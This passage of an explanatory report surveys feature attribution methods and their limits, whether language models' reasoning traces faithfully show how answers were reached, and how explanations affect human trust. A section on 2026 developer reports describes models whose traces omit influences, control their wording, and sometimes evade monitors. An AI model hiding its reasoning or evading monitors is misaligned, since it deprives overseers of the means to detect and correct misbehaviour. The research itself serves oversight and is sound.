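Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to a model's inputs under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from a base value, which is the model's expected output before any input is known. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Because the change can depend on the order, the calculation averages over every possible order. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample.

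The scores always add up to the difference between the output and the base value. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of assigning scores has this property and two others they consider desirable. One of the other two, consistency, means that an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

The program has to put something in place of an input it hasn't revealed yet. It may use a fixed baseline, such as zero, or average over values from the training data, and this choice can change the scores.

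The method works very well for Ana's one-unit network. At ten minutes the level is 80 litres. With a baseline of zero for both readings, the first pair of weights gives the level a score of 80 and the minutes 0, the second gives 0 and 80, and the third gives 40 and 40. The engineers could see from these scores which pair they had sold. But the scores are for the sum that the unit computes, and few networks are as simple as a sum, where each reading adds the same amount whatever the other reading is.

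### Two models with the same scores

Consider two models, each with two inputs that can be 0 or 1. Model A outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Model B outputs the average of its inputs. The case to explain is (1,1), where both models output 1, and the baseline is (0,0), where both output 0.

For model A, revealing the first input leaves the output at 0, and then revealing the second raises it to 1, so the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. In the opposite order, the second input gets 0 and the first gets 1. The average for each input is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

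For model B, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 0.5, and the other raises it from 0.5 to 1. Each input gets 0.5 in both orders, so its average is also 0.5.

| Model | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,1) | Shapley scores at (1,1) | Output at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both inputs needed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| B: average of the inputs | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

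Someone who sees scores of 0.5 and 0.5 might reasonably expect the output to halve if the second input drops to 0. That is true of model B but not of model A. A model that outputs 1 if *either* input is 1 also gets these scores, and its output at (1,0) stays at 1. The scores are accurate and easy to read, but they don't let her predict the output at (1,0), so they are not real process information.

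Ana could run into the same trouble if the engineers scored the decision to open the valve instead of the sum behind it. With the third pair of weights, neither a level of 80 nor a time of ten minutes opens the valve alone, so each reading gets a score of 0.5. A controller that opens only when the level has reached 80 and ten minutes have passed would get the same scores. But if the sensor sticks at 60, the controller with the third pair of weights opens after twelve and a half minutes, just as the tank fills, while the other controller never opens.

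The problem comes from interactions, where one input's effect depends on another. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) measures these separately, as the effect two inputs have together beyond their individual effects. At (1,1), this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for model A and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for model B, so the measure distinguishes the two models. Including interactions makes the explanation longer, because a controller with forty readings has 780 pairs, and three or more readings may interact as well.

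SHAP can give a score of zero to the input that determines the output. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes how to build models with this fault, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a family of them. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever its first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it outputs −2 if the second input is 0 and 2 if the second input is 1. If all four cases are equally likely, the base value is 0.5. At (1,1), revealing the first input before the second moves the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and revealing it after the second moves it from 1.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so the first input scores 0, while the second scores 0.5, even though the second has no effect when the first is 1. SHAP calculates these scores correctly, but from averages that include the irrelevant cases where the first input is 0.

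### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

A saliency map shows which pixels mattered to an image classifier. The simplest kind uses the same calculus as training, but applies it to the pixels instead of the weights. It calculates how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and draws the most influential pixels brightest. Integrated Gradients, a popular variant, repeats this at many steps between a blank image and the real one, averages the results, and multiplies them by each pixel's difference from the blank image. It shares SHAP's weakness, since it also scores the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 if model A multiplies them. Guided Backprop discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the layers, and Grad-CAM uses a late layer to produce a coarser map.

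Saliency maps often trace the outline of the object, which makes them look right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backprop's maps did not change, however much of the network was randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

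In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. They also ran an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a network or training, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

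A method's failure on the test with ordinary photographs may partly reflect the photographs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, and a misleading map can depend on them too. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces a new image classifier.

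### Why the scores may be no better than guessing

Suppose a bank's model approves loans using only income. SHAP scores must add up to the model's output minus its average output, so income, as the only input, gets a score equal to the applicant's chance of approval minus the average chance. This score is the same whether the model favours slightly higher incomes or penalises them. An applicant who sees a large positive score for income therefore can't tell whether earning more would help her.

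Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove something similar for models with many inputs. Their theorem covers every method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline, and if the model just adds the effects of its inputs, an input's score must not depend on the other inputs. For any two ways a model might behave near a given case, there are two models, one behaving each way, for which the method gives the input in question the same score. Someone who has only the scores therefore can't reliably do better than guessing which kind of model she has.

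This is a worst-case result about all the models a flexible network could represent, and training might rarely produce the models for which the scores fail. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the scores showed which way to move an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image tests were rather harsh because they scored single pixels, while people usually look at regions.

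### Which explanation, and which measure of it?

Running several feature-importance methods may not settle how a model works, because the methods can disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same output. One described a loan denial in which one method counted bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

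Measuring how faithful an explanation is to the model does not settle the question, because the measures can conflict. Suppose a bank's model denies a loan to anyone with high debts or a past bankruptcy. An applicant has both, but the explanation for her denial names only the bankruptcy. One common measure, sufficiency, keeps the bankruptcy and removes everything else. The model still denies the loan, so the explanation scores well. Another, comprehensiveness, removes only the bankruptcy. The model still denies the loan because of the debts, so the same explanation scores badly.

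Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that measures of faithfulness can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until people decide what an explanation claims and what it is for. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. An applicant refused because of debts and a bankruptcy needs to hear about both to know what to put right. Shanklin and colleagues found that, even with the purpose fixed, the law and the form of the notice justified only some of the choices in one bank's procedure for selecting reasons.

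Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them, including the baseline. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that researchers should stop explaining opaque models to users after the fact. They want experts to verify the outputs and specialists to study the models' internals instead, though they accept attribution as a debugging tool. Researchers have also begun to apply SHAP to features inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that the direction of the scores was not faithful in a test on sentiment, but the test used too few features to rule out a modest real relationship.

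### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

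An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple formula to COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The formula depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. She also shows saliency maps of one photograph that look almost identical whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

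Cynthia Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three if-then rules based on age and number of past crimes, and it predicts arrests equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods her team compared differed by at most 1% on the same data. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and its most accurate models in the end were simple. Where this holds, nobody has to choose between a readable system and one that misses fewer tumours. But much of this evidence comes from her own projects. She also acknowledged that deep networks had a large advantage in image recognition,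 though she thought designers could make them partly readable without losing accuracy.

Her argument is much weaker for language. A defendant's age means the same thing regardless of the other entries on the form, but a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a short list of rules about words doesn't work well. Nobody has built a readable model that summarises contracts or answers open-ended questions nearly as well as a neural network, so the alternative to an opaque model for those tasks is a person. Some tasks can be divided, however. A bank could use a language model to extract income and debts from an applicant's documents, have an employee check the figures, and then use a written rule to make the decision.

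### Finding an irrelevant cue

Attribution is most useful for showing that a model relies on something it shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier for messages about Christianity and atheism correctly sorted 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right only 57% of the time on religious and atheist websites, which lacked these headers. A version trained without many of these cues was right less often on the original test (89%) but more often on the websites (69%).

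They also trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of the students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and afterwards 25 did. Anyone can test whether the classifier relies on snow by giving it a photograph of a husky in snow. An explanation can be useful here even if it is only roughly faithful, because it suggests what to test.

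A map or list of scores is much less informative when it shows no suspicious cue. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival because their Shapley values were close to zero. Scores near zero don't establish that. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times. They calculate that a test with about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided that the model's output can't jump suddenly when a pixel changes slightly.

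## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Feature attribution depends on a separate program that scores a model's inputs. Many language models write a passage of planning, calculation and revision before they answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. This looks much more like an explanation than a set of scores does. If the trace is accurate, a user can read in ordinary English how the model reached its answer.

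### How the trace becomes part of the computation

A language model produces one word or word fragment at a time, and it computes each one from the user's question and everything it has written so far. Its written reasoning is therefore part of its input as well as its output.

A model asked to multiply 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. By the time it computes the total, 340 and 68 are already in its input, so it only has to add them, which is much easier than multiplying 17 by 24 in one step. Developers reinforce this use of written steps by training models on problems with known answers and rewarding reasoning that leads to correct answers. Because the reward depends on the answer, this training does not directly reward written reasoning for describing the computation accurately.

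The trace also leaves out much of the computation, such as how the network added 340 and 68 in its internal activations. The network may even have computed 408 before the model wrote the first line, in which case the written steps didn't affect the answer. One way to test this is to change 340 to 350 in the trace and have the model continue from there. If it then writes 418, the answer depended on the written number. If it still writes 408, the model either corrected the number or never used it. Many experiments on traces are variations on this test.

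Users of commercial products often can't see the trace, and they may mistake other text for it.

| Text | How it arises | Could it have affected the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it before answering | Yes, because it is in the model's input when the model writes the answer |
| Reasoning summary | Software condenses the trace for display | No, though the trace behind it could |
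| Explanation after the answer | The model writes it when a user asks for its reasons | No, because the answer already existed |

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary of a model's reasoning may drop the hesitations and changes of mind that would help a reader judge how confident to be, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. This worry is reasonable, but their experiments did not test summaries.

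An explanation that a model writes after answering can be correct. But if a user asks how the model multiplied 17 by 24, it will probably describe the schoolbook method whether or not it used that method, because that is how people usually explain multiplication.

### The hint test

Researchers don't know the true reasons for most of a model's answers, so they plant one. The usual procedure is as follows:

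1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

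Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail did not make a trace more trustworthy.

Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

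The difference between those rates affects how much a reader can learn from a trace that doesn't mention the hint. Suppose hints change 300 of a model's 1,000 answers, or 30%, which is close to the rate in Young's study, and that none of the other 700 traces mentions the hint. If 25% of the traces for changed answers mention it, 225 don't. The hint then changed the answer in 225 of the 925 traces without a mention, or 24%, so finding no mention lowers the reader's estimate only from 30% to 24%. If 90% of the traces for changed answers mention the hint, it changed the answer in only 30 of the 730 traces without a mention, and her estimate falls to 4%.

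These rates depend on what the scorer counts as mentioning a hint. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Some of the apparent improvement since 2025 may therefore come from differences in scoring. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's traces mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

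Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are much shorter than traces and omit most of what the traces contain.

In ordinary use, a misleading influence may come from a document or an old email rather than the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested such influences on 15 open-weight models. They asked the models for opinions on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied information about the user's outlook either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. The information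 was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. They then checked whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views, which is a stricter standard than mentioning them.

For all 15 models, traces recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, even though the text was identical. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Traces also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the user's views. The absolute rates depend on which language model does the scoring, but both patterns also appeared with a second scoring model. A more serious doubt is that the answers took the user's side only 43% to 58% of the time on questions with two sides, so some might have been the same without the information. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding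 cases in which the model took a firm position when told nothing about the user.

A user who suspects that a remark in her question swayed the model can test the remark as she would a retrieved document, by changing it and asking again. She will usually learn more this way than by searching the trace for a mention of the remark's influence. Like the hint test, though, this method only checks for an influence that someone has already thought of.

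### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

A reasoning trace might mention everything relevant and still mislead readers about how its steps depend on one another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify which sentences in a trace influenced later ones.

Researchers collected reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 grade-school maths problems and split them into sentences, or steps. To test whether a step depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier step, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later step again. If its meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted step. They turned off random sampling so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new versions from 0 to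 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded ratings in between.

They then recruited 80 people with university degrees whose first language was English, paid them, and offered bonuses for high scores. Each person answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target step and marked four earlier steps, exactly one of which would change the target step if deleted. It also showed how the target step would have begun without that earlier step. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

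In one of the paper's examples, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target step says each sprint is 60 metres. The correct choice of earlier step is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model's next sentence was about what to find first. But a reader would naturally choose the step that quotes the distance from the problem.

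The participants averaged 29%, with scores ranging from 12% to 48%. Scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. With 80 people, an average of 29% is reliably but only slightly better than guessing on these particular questions.

Agreement among participants was a poor sign that they were right. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, and that answer was correct 40% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 42%, but its results section gives 40% (10 out of 25), and only the second figure is possible with 25 questions. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, so how misleading a trace is seems to depend on the model.

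Every sentence in these traces was easy to read, yet readers couldn't predict what would happen if someone removed one. Real information about the model's process should make such predictions possible. However, the test was about what shapes the next sentence, and many of those influences may not affect the answer. The answer to the sprint problem would presumably be 540 metres whichever sentence came next. Both models solved all 15 problems, which may have been too easy for the traces to matter much.

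### How much a step changes the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the final answer. Suppose a model has written part of a trace. Let *V* be the probability that it will reach a particular final answer if it continues from this point, and let *Q* be the same probability after the next step has been added to the trace. The importance of the step, which Du and colleagues call its advantage, is

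*A* = *Q* − *V*

They estimated these probabilities by running the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached its original answer.

The paper's opening example comes from a competition geometry problem. One step in the model's reasoning raises the possibility of an error in setting up the problem, and a later step raises the possibility that point A has the wrong coordinates. Both read like ordinary double-checking. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, so *A* = 0. The second led to the discovery of a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, so *A* was about 0.42.

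In the smallest model that Du and colleagues tested, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Smaller changes are hard to detect with 50 runs, because an estimate from that many runs can easily be off by 7 points or more. Almost every trace for hard competition problems had at least one consequential step, while traces for easier problems often had none.

A model may rely on a step even if the step's advantage is zero. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 will write that 17 × 20 is 340 in nearly every attempt, so its chance of reaching 408 is about the same before and after that line, and *A* is close to 0. But if someone changed the line to 350, the answer might well change to 418. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and define an important step as one that changes what the model was likely to do. Their measure is good at finding moments of discovery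 but often misses routine steps that the answer depends on.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the text of a trace reveals which steps are consequential. They had language models judge the steps, including some they trained for the task. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained models rated in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential, about as many as the noise in the measurements allows. In traces that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% were. The researchers suspect that traces with wrong answers are easier to judge partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the wrong answer.

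They also gave a model 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly, with and without a hint that the author had done nothing wrong. Adding the hint raised the share of responses that agreed with it from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In the other hinted traces, the verdict was nearly certain before the trace began. The hint test could miss this, because a trace could mention the hint and pass even if none of its reasoning had a detectable effect on the answer.

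### When the model needs its trace

Defenders of traces can reply that many of these experiments use problems a model could solve without writing anything down. A student adding 2 and 3 may not need the working her teacher makes her show, but she will need it to divide 8,316 by 27. If a task is too hard for the network to do in one go, the answer has to depend on what the model writes.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether an error in the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, carries through to its answer. They took questions the model had answered correctly, changed one step in the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They counted an error as carrying through if the model then gave a wrong answer.

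| Type of question | Model's usual accuracy | Planted errors that carried through |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The rows aren't quite comparable, because the errors in the maths problems were wrong numbers and operations, while the others were wrong statements. But when Jia and Mu inserted numerical errors in hard multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% carried through, about 16 times the rate for grade-school maths. Fewer errors carried through overall in a model trained to reason at length.

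On the grade-school problems, the model silently ignored the error 94.5% of the time. Levy and colleagues drew their problems from the same collection, so their participants may have been looking for dependencies in traces that barely affected the answers, though the two studies used different models.

Jia and Mu consider both easy and hard tasks bad for anyone monitoring a model. On easy tasks the trace carries no information, and on hard ones an error in the trace spreads before anyone can stop it. Hard tasks are more promising for a user who wants to understand an answer. If the model depends on its written steps, someone who finds a wrong step has probably found why the answer is wrong. That dependence is uncertain, because a model may accept a planted error on a hard question only because it can't recognise the error, even if its answer would have depended less on a trace it wrote itself.

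In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a similar distinction between written reasoning that rationalises an answer and written reasoning that computes it. The second kind should be harder to fake, because the model would not reach the answer if it left out the steps that produce it.

A model may need its written trace to reach an answer even if the trace describes the computation badly. Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that models can use meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, as room for extra computation. Words could play the same role, in which case deleting them would ruin the answer even though they don't explain it. Researchers therefore need to test both whether the model needs the trace and whether changing the trace's meaning changes the answer in the expected way. In the multiplication example, the model would pass the second test if 350 in the trace led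 it to answer 418.

### A flaw in tests that corrupt the trace

Some tests of this kind have led researchers to identify the wrong steps as important. In a common method, researchers corrupt the beginning, middle or end of a finished trace, give it to a model, and assume that the important computation happens in the part whose corruption harms the answer most. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, noticed that the traces in popular maths benchmarks end with a line that states the answer. Corrupting the end also corrupts that line, which the model may simply be copying.

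Garcia removed the answer line from 300 maths traces and left the reasoning unchanged. Corrupting the last third of the trace then cut a small model's accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 76 when the answer line was present. When he paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line, models with 3 to 7 billion weights repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-weight model in 30%, and a 32-billion-weight model in about 1%.

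The effect seems to fade in larger models, so it may not apply to the systems most people use. It also concerns models that read a finished trace. When Garcia checked models as they wrote their own traces, fewer than 5% of the final answers were settled early, which suggests the writing contributed to the answers. He recommends that researchers first check whether the model can answer from the question alone, then record where the trace states the answer, and then corrupt each part of the trace in turn.

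This flaw doesn't affect Du and colleagues' results, because they left the traces intact. It may affect Jia and Mu's planted statements, since some of them confidently state a wrong answer, but it doesn't affect their numerical errors. The hint test never corrupts the trace, so Garcia's result doesn't change its findings.

### What developers reported about monitorability in 2026

Developers read reasoning traces mainly to catch misbehaviour. They call a model monitorable to the extent that a person or machine can detect from its trace what it did or why. A model can be monitorable even if its trace doesn't match its computation in every detail. For example, if an agent writes that it will skip the safety check, that is useful to its monitor even if the network reached the decision in some other way.

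A trace can also be useless to a monitor for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Li and colleagues asked models to find security flaws in computer code, then had a jury of three other models grade the analyses. The jury saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. For one model, the jury's verdicts matched human verdicts 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case the jury unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that two human reviewers rejected as technically impossible. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly detected when a hint had changed an answer, but so did a rule based only on the answer. A good detection rate is therefore evidence that a trace is useful only if the monitor does worse without it.

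In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity in a joint paper. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models.

In OpenAI's tests, a second model, the monitor, reads the trace and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a piece of added information influenced its answer. Most of the decline came from traces that were shorter or nearly empty and left out what the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests but not all of them. On a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the traces looked independent of it. Astra's final answers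 on these questions cited the information more often than Sol's did. This is the reverse of Young's pattern, in which traces mentioned a hint far more often than answers did, so a reader can't assume that the trace always reveals more than the answer.

The argument that models need their written reasoning is also weakening. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks a model could do this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take people. Written reasoning for one of these tasks may be as unnecessary as written working for a grade-school sum. News reports said that Astra's network passes its input through some of its layers repeatedly, which would allow more reasoning without text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies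 and Bearman, 2026) says that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at following instructions about how to write its trace, such as using only lowercase letters. For traces of 750 to 1,250 word fragments, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra could change the wording of its trace on request and still solve the problem, which suggests that the wording is only loosely tied to the computation. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, mostly in tests that told it to.

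The other two leading developers have described milder problems. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its trace slightly better than an earlier version. Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but described its traces as legible and informative and found no increase in the model's control over them. The companies use different measures, so their statements can't be used to rank the models.

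Written reasoning may also be getting harder to read. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published extracts from its agents' traces in an incident report, it added plain-language interpretations, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. A user who relied on such an interpretation would again be reading a summary rather than the trace itself.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the 2025 paper, wrote in September that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", which he feared confused reporting might start. TNW (2026) noted that some of those who were publicly disagreeing with him had signed the same paper. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their traces. It expects that a few more declines like Astra's would leave it much less confident of detecting many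 kinds of misbehaviour, and it is investigating methods that examine a network's activations instead of its text.

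## How do explanations and visible reasoning change people's trust?

Few people who use a language model will test its reasoning trace by deleting a step to see whether the answer changes. Most read the answer, perhaps skim the reasoning, and decide whether to believe it. The reasoning can change their trust even if it doesn't describe the model's computation faithfully. That change is an improvement only if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

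### Feeling that one understands

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then asked the same people to write out, step by step, how each device works, and to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because people found they couldn't write down the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for facts or procedures, where people judged their own knowledge fairly well. One cause the researchers proposed is that people who can see a device's parts mistake what they see for what they know.

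A reasoning trace has many visible parts. Someone who reads that the model restated the problem, tried two approaches and checked its units may feel that she knows how it got the answer, and ordinary use never tests whether she does. People can test their understanding of a zip by writing out how it works. The equivalent test for a trace would be to predict what the model would have written without a particular step. Levy and colleagues' participants did barely better than chance on a similar task.

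An explanation can influence people even if it contains no information. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had researchers ask people queuing for a photocopier to let them go first. When they had five pages to copy and gave no reason, about 60% of people agreed. When they added "because I have to make copies", which told people nothing new, more than 90% agreed. But when they had twenty pages to copy, the empty reason made no difference.

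Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with either no explanation for the recommendations, a real one, or text that looked like an explanation but gave no information. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The participants also had little to lose from a bad recommendation, and Langer's result with twenty pages suggests that people may read more carefully when they have more to lose.

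### Explanations of conventional models

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) studied people who understood a model. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple pricing formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the number by which the formula multiplied each fact, while others saw only the price it predicted.

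Participants who could see the workings of the two-fact formula were better at predicting its prices, so they had real process information, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. Participants who saw the workings were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as the formula's price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded them.

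This is a problem for the view that understanding leads to appropriate trust. The participants could have worked out that a formula adding to the price for each bathroom would overprice that apartment, but few seem to have asked whether the rule suited the case. Ana asked that question about the new tank because she was thinking about floods. People can have the information they need for the second half of the process basis and not use it.

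Gagan Bansal, who led the assembly-line study of error boundaries, published another experiment with other colleagues in 2021. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

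In a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it. Explanations could produce this correlation by making people trust right answers more or by making them trust all answers more. Even trust that matches a system's overall accuracy may not improve people's decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, showing the system's confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because they couldn't tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores.

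To find out whether an explanation helps, experimenters need to measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if it widens the gap between these two rates. If both rates rise by the same amount, the explanation has only made people more willing to accept answers.

### Explanations, passages and sources

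Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a language model's answers to general-knowledge questions and varied whether the answers came with explanations or sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response listed sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

The sources may have helped partly by looking respectable. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that Kim's participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and that Kim's team had chosen sources with correct information. A product that cites poor sources might get the same boost without deserving it.

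Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of helping people check what an AI has extracted from a document. Their 162 participants read tables of facts that a language model had taken from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the entries were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method had picked as the best match for the entry. A third saw a language model's explanation and no article text.

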